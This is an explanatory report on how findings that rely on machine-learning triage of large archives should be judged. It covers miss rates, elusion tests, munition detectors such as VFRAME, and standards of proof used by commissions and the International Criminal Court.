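# Evidentiary standards for findings from AI-assisted triage in accountability investigations

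## How triage enters an investigation and what it can do to a finding

In AI-assisted triage, a machine learning system selects which parts of a large body of material people will examine. It scores each item (a video, a document, a satellite image, the log of an AI model's run), and investigators look at the items that score highly. An accountability investigation seeks to establish who did what, so that a court, a regulator or the public can hold someone responsible. Lawyers have searched company emails by machine for years, and war crimes investigators now search video archives the same way. Anyone who investigates an AI incident or checks compliance with a treaty is also likely to end up with more material than their staff can examine.

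Investigations can collect very large volumes of material. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (2024), which the United Nations Human Rights Council created to carry out judicial investigations, reported almost 28 million items from over 900 sources, including witness statements, photographs, social media posts and forensic evidence. One person spending a minute on each item would need about 230 years of full-time work. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (2026) later reported a computer vision platform that detects designated objects, such as specific weapons and insignia, in more than 5 million photos and videos. Analysts use it to pursue particular lines of inquiry. It also identifies graphic images, which helps protect staff from the trauma of viewing them.

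### The path of one item

Suppose a villager films the aftermath of an airstrike on a phone. The forty-second video shows smoke, a collapsed roof, people shouting and, for about a second, an aircraft. The villager posts the video, and an investigator saves the post with its web address, upload time and a hash value, a digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the file. The video is now in the collection, which is all the items the triage system searches.

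Analysts have asked an AI triage system to find military aircraft, and it scores one video 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone has also chosen a threshold, the score an item needs before a person sees it. If the threshold is 0.5, a reviewer watches the video, judges it relevant and passes it on for verification, which establishes whether an item is authentic and shows what its source claims. Colleagues match the roofline in the video to satellite imagery and compare the video with a witness's account. The video eventually supports a statement in a published report that an aircraft struck a particular village on a particular date. That statement is a finding, a conclusion of fact that the investigation is prepared to defend.

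The video could have been lost at almost any stage. If nobody in the village had a phone, or the platform deleted the post before an investigator captured it, the collection would have a coverage gap that no scoring could fix. If the aircraft filled too few pixels, the system might score the video at 0.31, and it would stay in the archive unwatched. Even with an accurate score, the video would go unseen if the threshold were 0.7, and whoever chose that threshold may well have been considering how many reviewers were available that month rather than how to find airstrikes. If the video did reach a reviewer, that person could be tired and mark it "not relevant" by mistake.

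Triage can also misread material. Mehandru and Koenig, in *ICTs, Social Media, & the Future of Human Rights*, say that common pitfalls of online material include misattribution (real footage with the wrong date, time or place), staging, and technical manipulation, such as swapping out military insignia. A triage system that looks for insignia will flag a video doctored in this way as readily as a genuine one. A person who examines the flagged video may catch the manipulation, but nobody has a chance to catch anything in a video that the system set aside.

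### The Berkeley Protocol and its cycle

A central reference for this kind of work is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley's law school published jointly with OHCHR, the office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. The Protocol draws on more than 150 consultations. It is written for people who gather online material about international crimes and human rights violations, such as investigators, lawyers, archivists and analysts at tribunals, national war crimes units, commissions of inquiry and non-governmental organisations. It is also for judges and others who must decide how far to trust the results. "Open source" here means information that any member of the public can observe, buy or request. The Protocol sets out principles and procedures but does not cover particular software, because software changes.

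It divides an investigation into six phases:

1. **Online inquiries.** Investigators search for new material and monitor sources they already know.
2. **Preliminary assessment.** They decide whether an item looks relevant and reliable enough to capture, whether it is likely to disappear, whether it is safe to download, and what duties come with holding it.
3. **Collection.** They capture the item. (The Protocol uses "collection" for the act of capture, not for the stored material.)
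4. **Preservation.** They store it so that it stays intact, retrievable and intelligible.
5. **Verification.** They evaluate the source, the file and the content, and compare the three for consistency.
6. **Investigative analysis.** They interpret the material, draw conclusions and identify gaps, which send them back to new inquiries.

Triage can enter an investigation at several points, though it is not itself one of the six phases, and the point of entry affects how serious a miss is. A tool that scores live posts works in the first two phases, before anyone has captured the posts. If it misses one, the loss may be permanent, because platforms remove content, and the graphic footage that could do most to establish a crime is among the most likely to be removed. The Myanmar platform instead searches a repository, so analysts can repeat the search later with a better model or a lower threshold.

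OHCHR and the Human Rights Center generally prefer item-by-item capture to bulk capture, on grounds of privacy, security and cost, even though the preceding point seems to favour capturing everything first and sorting it afterwards. They also note that prosecutors may later have to review everything collected in order to disclose what helps the defence. But they are equally firm that investigators must not collect too little, so an investigation that relies on triage has to balance the two concerns.

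### Why a score is only a lead

The natural defence of triage is that a machine score is a lead and nobody offers it as evidence. Mehandru and Koenig describe lead information as information that points investigators to potential evidence, such as a witness or a document. OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley define evidence as proof of a fact, for use in an investigation or at a hearing, and caution against applying the word to information in general. The International Nuremberg Principles Academy's *E-Procedure* (2025) treats information and evidence as the same in substance and distinguishes them largely by how far the material has moved through the process.

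The villager's video can begin as information and become evidence, but its triage score of 0.62 cannot. The score reflects how closely some frames resemble the examples from which the model learned. It is not the probability that an aircraft bombed the village, and unless someone has calibrated the system, it is not the probability that the video shows an aircraft either. A score can justify spending a minute on the video, but people have to work out what the video shows from landmarks, shadows, metadata, the uploader's history and other sources.

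When reviewers check a video properly, there is a good argument that it hardly matters how they found it. If an anonymous caller tells the police to dig in a particular garden and they find a body, the caller's reliability no longer has much to do with whether there is a body. A wrong flag takes up some of a reviewer's time. This argument applies only to the items that people looked at, and many findings also depend on the rest.

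### Measuring hits and misses

The usual measures of triage performance come from information retrieval, the study of search systems. As an example, an invented collection of 100,000 videos contains 1,000 relevant ones, meaning videos that show an attack of the type under investigation.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Set aside | 200 | 97,800 | 98,000 |
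| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

- **Recall** is the share of all relevant items that the process found: 800 of 1,000, or 80%.
- **Miss rate** is one minus recall: 200 of 1,000, or 20%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are relevant: 800 of 2,000, or 40%.
- **Prevalence** is the share of relevant items in the whole collection: 1,000 of 100,000, or 1%.
- **Elusion rate** is the share of relevant items among those the system set aside: 200 of 98,000, or about 0.2%.

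The miss rate and the elusion rate are both calculated from the same 200 missed videos. If an investigator accurately reports that only 0.2% of the discarded material was relevant, most readers will think the search missed almost nothing, when it missed a fifth of the relevant videos. Overall accuracy is even more misleading, because this system sorted 98.6% of the videos correctly, but a system that flagged nothing would have sorted 99% correctly.

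Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, so reviewers must watch more irrelevant videos for each additional relevant one they find. In a real investigation, they learn the top row of the table by doing the review. They know that the discard pile holds 98,000 videos, but they can only estimate how many of those are relevant (200 in the table) by sampling the pile.

### Four kinds of claim

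In *King's-led project explores responsible use of AI in military violence investigations* (King's College London, 2026), the digital media scholar David Young writes that machine learning raises questions about "the kind of claims one can responsibly make". Young co-leads a project that is training an image-analysis tool on the Syria archive of Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. These questions matter because the same search can be good enough to support one claim but useless for another.

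Triage does little to weaken a finding that a single event occurred, such as "An aircraft struck this village on 4 May." If the video and its corroboration stand up, the 200 missed videos do not make the strike any less real. Other claims in the finding are more vulnerable. For example, "The strike hit civilians, and there were no fighters nearby" also claims an absence, and a discarded video might show the fighters. OHCHR and the Human Rights Center list investigating both incriminating and exonerating circumstances among an investigator's common duties, and a triage system that looks only for signs of guilt neglects the exonerating ones.

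A search's recall for videos cannot be used directly to correct a count of attacks, because an attack may leave several videos and finding any one of them is enough to count it. Suppose there were 100 attacks, of which 50 left one video each and 50 left five each, and the search has a one in five chance of missing any given video, independently of the rest. It will find about 40 of the attacks with one video and practically all of the others, since the chance of missing all five videos is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. The investigators will therefore count about 90 attacks. If they divide that figure by their 80% recall, they will get about 112, which is too many. Real misses tend to cluster, which makes the calculation harder. The investigators can defend "at least 90", provided they have not counted two videos of one attack as two attacks.

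Investigators can also support a claim about a pattern without knowing the total number of incidents. *Myanmar Mechanism investigations reveal deliberate attacks on civilians by the Myanmar military* (2026), from the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, reports a pattern of deliberate aerial attacks on civilians. Enough verified attacks can support that finding even if investigators missed many more.

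The same release also reports that the military escalated its aerial attacks in the lead-up to elections. The Mechanism has witnesses and satellite imagery to draw on, but if this comparison rested on machine-flagged video alone, the Mechanism would need to know that its search worked equally well on footage from both periods. Comparisons between warring parties raise the same difficulty. Suppose sides A and B each commit 500 attacks, and each attack is recorded in one video. The system has learned side A's insignia thoroughly and finds 90% of A's videos, but it finds only 60% of B's. The investigators see 450 attacks by A and 300 by B, and conclude that A committed 50% more attacks, although both sides committed the same number. The system's overall recall is a respectable 75%, but that figure does not reveal the difference in recall between the two sides.

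Comparing the two sides requires equal recall and equal coverage, so a poor search can give a more accurate comparison than a good one whose recall is unequal. With recall of 50% for both sides, the investigators would find 250 attacks by each and compare them correctly. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar was careful on this point in its 2024 report, which said that the great majority of the *information it had collected* concerned crimes by the security forces and affiliated militias. That claim about the archive is safer than a claim about who committed what share of the crimes.

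A negative finding such as "We found no violation" describes the result of a search, but readers will take it to mean that no violation happened. How strongly it supports that conclusion depends on how likely the search was to find a violation if there had been one. Suppose investigators initially put the probability of a massacre at 50%. If a massacre would certainly have left one video in the collection, and the triage system's recall is 80%, an empty search lowers that probability to about 17%. If there was only a 50% chance that someone filmed the massacre and the footage reached the collection, the same empty search lowers it only to about 38%. Even a perfect triage system would lower it only to about 33%, because the remaining doubt comes from gaps in the collection.

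Coverage of some crimes is very thin. OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley observe that sexual violence often happens in private and is hard to capture on video, that women who share a phone with male relatives may not discuss it online, and that survivors often use coded language. An archive of social media video that shows no sign of rape therefore provides almost no evidence about whether rape occurred. A prosecutor's report that a machine search found nothing helpful to the accused is also a negative finding, and the same reasoning applies to it.

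### Standards of proof

The standard of proof, which is the degree of certainty a fact-finder must reach before accepting a claim, depends on who is making the finding. According to OHCHR's 2015 guidance for commissions of inquiry and fact-finding missions, these bodies do not determine guilt as courts do, so they do not apply the criminal standard. Most have used reasonable suspicion or reasonable grounds to believe. OHCHR also asks every commission to name its standard and explain it in its report. Courts are stricter. Under the *Rome Statute*, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, judges may convict only if the evidence convinces them beyond reasonable doubt. To get a charge past the court's pre-trial judges, the prosecutor needs substantial grounds to believe that the person committed the crime.

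| Standard, roughly from lower to higher | Who uses it |
|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | The commissions on Darfur (2004), Timor-Leste (2006) and Guinea (2009), for individual suspects; the UN mapping exercise in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (2008), for incidents |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | The commissions on Syria (2011–2014) and North Korea (2013) |
| Substantial grounds to believe | The International Criminal Court, to confirm charges before trial |
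| Balance of probabilities (more likely than not) | The mission on the Gaza flotilla (2010); the commission on Libya (2011) |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | The International Criminal Court, to convict |

The labels are less precise than the table suggests. OHCHR lists the flotilla mission under balance of probabilities, but the mission's members wrote that they "felt sure of their conclusions", which suggests they were much more than 51% confident.

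Several of the commissions' formulas require evidence to be consistent with other information. The Syria commission, for instance, described an incident if it had "a reliable body of evidence, consistent with other information". Investigators can check consistency only against information that somebody has seen. If the triage system set aside three videos that contradict the account, the evidence will look consistent because nobody has seen them. A low standard also does little to help support claims about totals or absences. One video and two witnesses may give reasonable grounds to believe that a village suffered an airstrike. But to have reasonable grounds to believe that it suffered *only* one, investigators need some reason to think that the search would have found a second.

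## How human rights investigators search large archives by machine

For years, investigators who searched conflict archives by machine were mostly looking for weapons. Much of this work began with the Syrian Archive, which a small team launched in 2014 to preserve war footage that people were sharing online. By January 2020 the archive held 3,314,265 items, according to Nesta, a British innovation foundation. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) puts the archive's video at 350,000 hours, which one person working full time would need about 175 years to watch. The team could check by hand when and where a particular video was filmed, but it had no practical way to find every video that showed a particular bomb. Harvey recounts in *VFRAME* that the computer vision project of that name began in 2017 to find out whether software could search the archive at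 all.

### Building and running a munition detector

Investigators first choose an object that may indicate a crime and looks distinctive on film. VFRAME chose the 9N235 and 9N210, two almost identical submunitions, which are the small bombs that a cluster weapon scatters over an area. Harvey and LeBrun (2023) explain in *Computer Vision Detection of Explosive Ordnance* that VFRAME chose them because they are common in footage from Ukraine, they have a recognisable shape with six black tail fins, and a design flaw leaves many of them unexploded on the ground, where people photograph them.

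Finding a cluster munition does not establish that anyone broke the law. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has joined the treaty that bans these weapons, so an investigator would still have to show, for example, that a particular attack was indiscriminate.

The next problem is a shortage of training images. A neural network usually needs thousands of labelled examples to learn to recognise an object, but in 2023 there were only hundreds of photographs of the 9N235/9N210 online, many of them duplicates. The Syrian Archive's team had already had this problem with other munitions. Students and researchers at Berkeley's Human Rights Center helped it label frames by hand, but Nesta reports that the hundreds of examples this produced were not enough.

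VFRAME solved this by making the pictures itself. In early 2022 its staff and Tech 4 Tracing, an arms control non-profit, visited a military bomb disposal centre in Europe and put a submunition, with the explosive removed, on a turntable. They took about 200 photographs and used photogrammetry software to combine them into a 3D model accurate to less than a millimetre. They then used the model to generate more than 10,000 images with different lighting, dirt, damage and camera lenses. Because the software sets the submunition's position in each scene, it can label the images automatically.

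A network trained on generated images can learn to recognise the look of computer graphics instead of the bomb. Harvey and LeBrun warn that such a detector will get misleadingly good scores if its developers also test it on generated images. Their team therefore printed life-size plastic replicas and photographed them outdoors, in mud and wet forest.

Kermode, Akturk and colleagues (2020), in *Objects of violence*, tried to solve the same problem in software while training models to find the Triple-Chaser, a tear gas grenade made by Safariland. They added a small second network that learned to distinguish photographs from generated images, and adjusted the main network until its internal features no longer revealed the difference. This helped a model that classifies whole images considerably, helped one that labels individual pixels less, and did not help one that outlines separate objects.

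During training, the network predicts whether and where the object appears in each image, and an algorithm adjusts the network to reduce its errors. The finished detector draws a box around anything that resembles the object and attaches a confidence score. Investigators then have to decide which detections to review. For a project with millions of videos, Harvey and LeBrun suggest reviewing detections above 90% first and going down to 79% when time permits. Kermode and colleagues use no fixed threshold. Their researchers start at the top of a ranked list and stop when the predictions no longer look right. This is a sensible use of working time, but hits can become rare long before they run out, and two researchers may stop in different places.

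The 9N235 detector processes video one still image, or frame, at a time. At full quality, it handles 43 frames a second on a powerful desktop computer. At that speed, one machine would take more than seven years to process 10 billion frames. Kermode and colleagues' workflow, mtriage, saves time by checking only one frame per second of video, but an object visible for only half a second then has about an even chance of falling between two samples.

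Finally, the hits go to researchers. In mtriage, each video appears as a timeline with red marks where the model has detected something, brighter for higher confidence, so a researcher can jump straight to those moments. At the Syrian Archive, researchers tag munitions in the frames they view, and developers use those tags to train the next version of the detector. This should improve the detector on the kinds of footage it already finds, but will help less with the kinds it misses unless researchers also tag videos they found in other ways.

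### The RBK-250 search

VFRAME's best-known result comes from a 2022 pilot with Mnemonic, which runs the Syrian Archive. Ars Electronica's *VFRAME*, written for an arts and technology prize, reports that the software searched over 3 million videos, or about 10 billion frames, and detected the RBK-250 cluster bomb in more than 1,000 of them. Meedan's *Using AI to investigate weapons trafficking and human rights violations* gives similar figures, with about 3.5 million videos processed and cluster munitions in around 1,000.

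A thousand leads on one type of bomb is a remarkable result for an investigator, but the figure counts only hits. Neither account gives the total number of videos the detector flagged, so readers can't calculate its precision. Neither reports a miss rate or any human review of a sample of the unflagged videos.

The detector could therefore have missed few or many relevant videos and still produced the same count. It missed about 110 if it found 90% of them, and about 1,000 if it found half. Casual checking would struggle to distinguish these cases, because even in the worse one, a person picking unflagged videos at random would have to watch about 3,000, on average, to find one RBK-250. Estimating recall when relevant videos are this rare requires more careful methods, which take up reviewers' time.

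In a related project, researchers trained a detector on synthetic images to find British-made cluster munitions in footage of airstrikes. Nesta reports that experts still had to verify the flagged videos and that the detector's precision was "still unclear" while benchmarking continued.

Each verified video of an RBK-250 bomb shows that the weapon was present somewhere in Syria, and together the videos may help establish a pattern of use. But the number of videos is not a count of attacks, and it cannot show by itself whether use of the bomb rose or fell.

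### The 9N235/9N210 test

Harvey and LeBrun did publish a test of their detector. It contains 2,099 labelled appearances of the submunition, from four sources:

| Source of the images | Labelled appearances |
|---|---:|
| Photographs and video of real submunitions, explosive removed | 727 |
| Photographs and video showing both real submunitions and replicas | 722 |
| Photographs and video of replicas only | 606 |
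| Photographs from social media | 44 |
| Total | 2,099 |

The detector found 2,076 of these, missed 23, and raised 63 false alarms, for a recall of 98.9% and a precision of 97.1%. Its F1 score, a kind of average that is high only when both recall and precision are high, was 0.98 at a confidence threshold of 0.641.

These are excellent results, but only 2% of the test resembles the material in a social media archive. If all 23 misses were among the 44 appearances in social media photographs, recall on social media would be 48%, and the overall score would be the same. There is no reason to think recall is that low, and Harvey and LeBrun show examples in which the detector handles compression and a partly hidden submunition, but the overall score cannot rule it out. Harvey and LeBrun also note that footage from Ukraine is sharper than footage from earlier conflicts, which is a reason not to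 apply the score to Syria.

Precision carries over to a new archive even less well, because it depends on how common the target is. In a hypothetical archive of 3 million videos, 1,000 show the submunition. A detector that finds 99% of those and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others will produce 990 correct hits and about 3,000 false ones, a precision of about 25%. Reviewers who had expected 97% might conclude that the software was broken, raise the threshold to reduce their workload, and so miss relevant videos.

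The developers also chose not to detect submunitions that have lost their nose and fins, because only a metal tube remains and detecting bare tubes would trigger too many false alarms. Harvey and LeBrun think this is right for searching online footage, although a mine clearance team would probably want to see the tubes. An investigator who cites the recall figure needs to know about this choice, since the detector could overlook a video that shows only a heavily damaged submunition, and the test would not count that as a miss even if the video mattered to a case.

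Harvey and LeBrun acknowledge most of these limits. They say that the scores depend entirely on a test set that outsiders cannot inspect, and that without recognised public benchmarks developers can too easily claim high success rates. They also say that publishing the images carries risks, because pictures taken in the field can reveal sensitive locations and realistic synthetic pictures of munitions could feed misinformation. They propose that an oversight committee with members from several organisations certify test sets. This would make detectors easier to compare, but a certified test would still not measure how much a detector missed in a particular archive.

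### mtriage and the manual search

Kermode and colleagues, of the research group Forensic Architecture and the company Element AI, compared machine searches with work a person had already done. Their main case was the Triple-Chaser, a tear gas grenade. United States exports of military equipment are usually public record, but exports of tear gas are not, so photographs of spent grenades are often the only way to learn which countries' forces have them.

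They trained their models on 700 detailed synthetic images and 20,000 simpler ones, mixed with ordinary photographs of other things, then tested them on a small set of real pictures. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly chosen picture with the grenade scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. This measure suits work in which people read down a ranked list. Models trained with synthetic images learned faster and performed better.

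They then tried the system on real sources. A trained researcher had spent a week searching online and found 173 images of the grenade. Mtriage scanned the same sources in a couple of hours. The paper does not report how many of the 173 images mtriage found, although they could have been used to test its recall. If it had found 150, for example, it would have missed at least 23 images that a person could find.

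The second case concerned the Battle of Ilovaisk, fought in eastern Ukraine in 2014, where investigators were checking allegations of a Russian military presence. An experienced researcher had collected 37 relevant videos in three weeks of full-time work. The team then searched YouTube with a few terms, found about 600 videos, and used mtriage to look for tanks in them, which took about four hours. The same researcher went through the ranked results and in under 20 minutes found two new videos that were instrumental to the investigation.

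This is good evidence that the manual search had missed something and that a machine could help find it. It is weaker evidence about speed, because the researcher already had three weeks of knowledge before those 20 minutes. It does not test synthetic training images, because the tank classifier was trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The paper does not report how many of the original 37 videos were among the 600, or whether anyone watched the low-ranked videos.

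The ranking put videos with a high proportion of positive frames first, which biased it toward short clips. A ten-second clip of a tank would rank above a ten-minute video in which a tank column passes for twenty seconds. The longer video might be more useful, because it may show more of the surroundings and so make it easier to work out where it was filmed.

Kermode and colleagues acknowledge that two cases cannot replace a larger study. They argue that classifier accuracy alone does not show whether the workflow is useful, and call for studies of researchers using it. *Into the crossfire* (2024) reports a similar study for text. Its researchers built a web interface that showed human rights analysts how a language model had classified reports of gun violence, and surveyed the analysts who used it. Such studies can show whether people find a tool helpful and understand its output. But users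 cannot easily notice relevant material that a tool has failed to show them, so their satisfaction is not evidence of high recall.

### Searching by words in 2025 and 2026

The projects described so far required months of preparation for each object. Vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, can instead score how well a typed phrase fits an image. *Smart Image Sorter*, a free tool from the investigative group Bellingcat, works this way. The user types labels, and the tool sorts a batch of images into a folder for each label without further training and saves the results in a spreadsheet.

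This makes searching much less work, but it also makes it easier to skip testing. VFRAME's developers needed a test set to know whether their detector worked, whereas a user of Bellingcat's tool can type "rocket launcher" and start looking at results within minutes. The tool comes with 32 sample images from Telegram groups, enough for a demonstration but far too few to estimate an error rate. If the user does not name a model, the tool uses the most downloaded one on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The same command could therefore run one model in March and another in September, and sort the same images differently.

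Forgione and Mahadinah (2026), in *Memorializing IHL violations in the age of AI*, report that Bellingcat, Mnemonic and Forensic Architecture now use AI in their investigations. The uses they list include reconstructing objects, analysing locations and synchronising footage from several cameras. They also ask how a court could rely on a model when nobody can explain why it identified a munition in a particular video. An arms expert can address this problem for a flagged video by looking at the frame and giving reasons that do not depend on the model.

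The fullest recent description of a machine search comes from Human Rights Watch's *None Can Run Away* (2026), a report on atrocities in Burkina Faso by the army, its allied militias and JNIM, an armed group affiliated with al-Qaeda. The organisation built software to process 36,243 videos from the state broadcaster's YouTube channel and 2,476 posts from ChirpWire, a platform that JNIM uses. It worked in stages:

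1. Speech recognition transcribed the videos, and text recognition extracted any writing in images from the ChirpWire posts.
2. A filter kept the items whose text mentioned armed activity or the chain of command.
3. A large language model extracted details from those items, such as military units, operations, and officers' names and ranks.
4. Researchers searched the resulting database by keyword, date, place, unit or name.

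Relevant material can be lost at each stage. If each of the four stages kept 95% of it, and their errors were independent, researchers would find about 81%. Names are probably easy to miss, because a keyword search may not match the spelling that speech recognition produces. The report notes two spellings of one commander's surname, Syriouma and Siryouma. Human Rights Watch explains the stages clearly, but its appendix does not name the language model or give an error rate for any stage.

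Human Rights Watch's report describes 57 incidents in which at least 1,837 civilians died. According to its methodology, this account rests on 450 interviews and on verified photographs, videos and satellite images, not on the software. Researchers used the database to corroborate witness accounts and to work out who commanded whom. For example, the software flagged a news segment that named the units and officers involved in Tchéfari 2, an operation in December 2023. The report cites the video, so readers can check it without trusting the software.

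Findings about command are more sensitive to missed material. Researchers established when officers took up and left their posts partly from news of handover ceremonies, so missing a broadcast could lead them to name the wrong person as commander on the day of a massacre. Human Rights Watch limits this risk by stating what it could and could not establish. For one captain, it gives the date of appointment and the last date on which it found him in the post. For several others, it says it could not establish whether they still held their positions when the killings occurred. A later discovery could add to those statements without making them false.

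The report also shows how easily errors can enter the description of a search. The appendix dates the start of collection to 15 September 2021, but the methodology chapter gives 15 September 2022. Both give the same item counts, so one of the dates is probably a slip. Still, the two dates give readers different answers about whether the software searched broadcasts from early 2022, when Burkina Faso had the first of that year's two coups.

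Human Rights Watch does not need machine triage for every investigation. The Independent's *The small team taking on war criminals with a laptop* (2026) describes how the organisation's eight-person digital investigations team examined an attack on a primary school in southern Iran. Over about a week, the team analysed scores of videos and photographs, few enough for people to review in full. The Burkina Faso search, by contrast, covered nearly 40,000 items.

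The United Nations' Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM) now has AI-supported translation from Burmese to English, as well as the image search platform described earlier. Translation becomes triage when an analyst searches the English text and reads only the documents that match. If the software mistranslates a military term, the search will miss the document, just as if a classifier had scored it too low. IIMM's July 2026 report to the Human Rights Council describes these tools but gives no accuracy figures for them.

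Staffing also affects what such tools can achieve. IIMM (2026) announced in its February bulletin that it would have to cut 20% of the posts funded by the UN's regular budget. The cuts will probably make it rely more on machine searches and leave fewer people to review the hits or check what the searches missed.

Smaller organisations increasingly get machine learning as part of their record-keeping software. HURIDOCS's *Annual Report 2025* lists new functions in Uwazi, its documentation platform for human rights groups, that extract information, recognise names and translate long documents. The platform holds more than 2.9 million records in 546 databases. A group that uses these functions may never think of them as a triage system, and so may never ask what they leave out.

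The prosecutor's office at the International Criminal Court has the broadest plans. In 2023 it announced Project Harmony, a new system for managing evidence, whose three main parts are OTPLink, eDiscovery and eVault (ICC, *Delivering Better*, 2023). *The Use of AI at the ICC* (Opinio Juris, 2023) lists the intended uses of AI, including translation, transcription, facial identification, pattern identification, targeted searches and the analysis of video and images. *Making the office a global technological leader* (Dalar Baysal, 2025) still describes the transformation as ongoing, so the 2023 list is better read as a plan than as a list of working tools.

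OTPLink lets victims, witnesses, organisations and governments send material straight to the prosecutor. Just Security's *Digital Evidence Collection at the Int'l Criminal Court* points out that some of them may send false or misleading material, and that illiteracy, language barriers and poor internet access will keep others from using the platform. Careful checking can catch some of the false material, but material from people who can't use the platform will still be missing.

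## Measuring what the system missed

None of the archive searches described so far came with an estimate of how much relevant material it missed. Litigation lawyers have made such estimates for years, because their opponents insist on them. In discovery, a stage of lawsuits in the United States, Ireland and elsewhere, each side must give the other the documents that bear on the dispute. The side that holds the documents runs the search, and its opponent never sees the documents that the search rejected.

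### How lawyers learned to distrust their searches

*Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident in the San Francisco Bay Area for material on 51 topics. They searched until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20%. Their results looked good because 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant. In a later experiment with other searchers, most thought they had found 51% to 60% of the relevant documents, but average recall was 7%.

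From 2006 to 2011, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested search methods by comparing their results with expert judgments. Keyword searches had an average recall of 57% in the first year, 22% in the second and 24% in the third. Two machine learning and rule-based methods did far better, and in 2011 Grossman and Cormack reported that they were at least as effective as having people read everything. But most of the automated methods tested did worse than manual review. Courts in several countries have since accepted machine-assisted review in principle, so lawyers now argue mainly about how well a particular search worked.

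Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that labels on flagged items alone cannot put any useful limit on the number of relevant items the system missed. Someone therefore has to look at the items it discarded.

### Sampling the whole collection

The most direct method is to draw a random sample from the entire collection and have an expert judge each item without knowing what the system made of it. The relevant items in the sample then serve as a test:

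Recall ≈ relevant sample items that the process found ÷ all relevant items in the sample

The law firm Redgrave did this in a June 2026 study, which Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, re-examined. The collection held 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. An expert judged 1,000 of them and found 73 relevant. A review that used an established machine learning tool had found 47 of the 73, for an estimated recall of 64%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 52% to 75%. (If researchers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, at least 95% of those intervals would contain the true value.)

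The interval is wide because recall is estimated from only the 73 relevant documents, and finding them took 1,000 judgments. Lawyers often say a sample of about 385 documents is enough for a margin of five percentage points, but Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (2026) that, for recall, all 385 must be relevant. If 3 in every 1,000 videos in a war archive are relevant, investigators would need to watch about 128,000 to find 385 relevant ones. At a minute each, that is about a year's work for one person.

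Grossman and Cormack also criticise the popular sample size of about 2,400, which supposedly gives an answer to within 2%. That margin is two percentage points *of the whole collection*. If only 0.3% of the collection is relevant, the margin is more than six times the quantity the lawyers want to measure.

### Sampling the discard pile

People have already reviewed the flagged items, so it is cheaper to sample only the rest. Lawyers call this an elusion test.

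Suppose a triage system searches 1,000,000 videos and flags 10,000, and reviewers confirm 2,000 of those as relevant. The reviewers then watch a random 3,000 of the 990,000 unflagged videos and find 3 relevant ones. The estimate takes two steps:

Missed items ≈ size of discard pile × relevant items in sample ÷ sample size = 990,000 × 3 ÷ 3,000 = 990

Recall ≈ items found ÷ (items found + missed items) = 2,000 ÷ 2,990 = 67%

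The estimate is imprecise despite 50 hours of viewing. Three relevant videos in a sample of 3,000 are consistent with an elusion rate from about 0.02% to 0.29%, or between 200 and 2,900 missed videos, so the 95% interval for recall runs from roughly 41% to 91%. One more relevant video in the sample would have lowered the recall estimate to 60%, and one fewer would have raised it to 75%.

A larger sample narrows the interval, but slowly. If the reviewers watched 12,000 unflagged videos and found 12 relevant ones, the estimate would still be 67%, with an interval of about 54% to 80%. Ahmadia and colleagues give a similar example, in which 10 relevant documents in a sample of 1,500 produce an estimated recall of 67% and an interval of 41% to 83%. They advise lawyers to report the whole interval and to explain that it is wide because relevant documents are rare.

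If a random sample of *n* items from the discard pile contains no relevant items, investigators can use the *rule of three* and be 95% confident that the elusion rate is no higher than 3/*n*. The rule works because, when a share *p* of the pile is relevant, the chance that the sample contains no relevant items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

With 3,000 videos, the limit is 0.1%, which still allows about 990 misses. The reviewers could watch 3,000 discarded videos, see nothing relevant, and be unable to rule out that the search had missed a third of the relevant material. (Grossman and Cormack give a limit of 0.23% for an empty sample of 1,600, where the rule of three gives 0.19%. They use a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.)

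The reviewers would have to watch about 29,700 discarded videos and find no misses among them to bring the limit down from 990 misses to 100. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no method can need far fewer unless it assumes something about where the misses are. A valid audit must examine on the order of *D*/*m* discards to rule out *m* misses in a discard pile of *D* items, even if the reviewers choose each item based on the previous ones and also label every flagged item.

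The Future Society/IEEE's 2023 *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* recommends a default sample of 6,000 when lawyers use search terms to exclude documents. It also concedes that at very low prevalence, no manageable sample may give a useful margin of error, and that lawyers must then look for other evidence. Grossman and Cormack suggest targeted searches of the discard pile for the kinds of document the system seems likely to have missed. An investigator could, for example, search the discarded videos for night footage from towns where witnesses reported strikes. This may turn up important material, but because the search is not random, the results can't be converted into a miss rate.

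### How a low elusion rate hides poor recall

The 0.1% elusion rate in this example is as misleading as the 0.2% in the earlier collection of 100,000 videos. How misleading it is depends on how many relevant videos the search found. Here is the same discard pile, with the same 990 misses, after four searches that each flagged 10,000 videos:

| Relevant videos found | Relevant videos missed | Elusion rate | Recall |
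|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9,000 | 990 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 2,000 | 990 | 0.1% | 67% |
| 500 | 990 | 0.1% | 34% |
| 100 | 990 | 0.1% | 9% |

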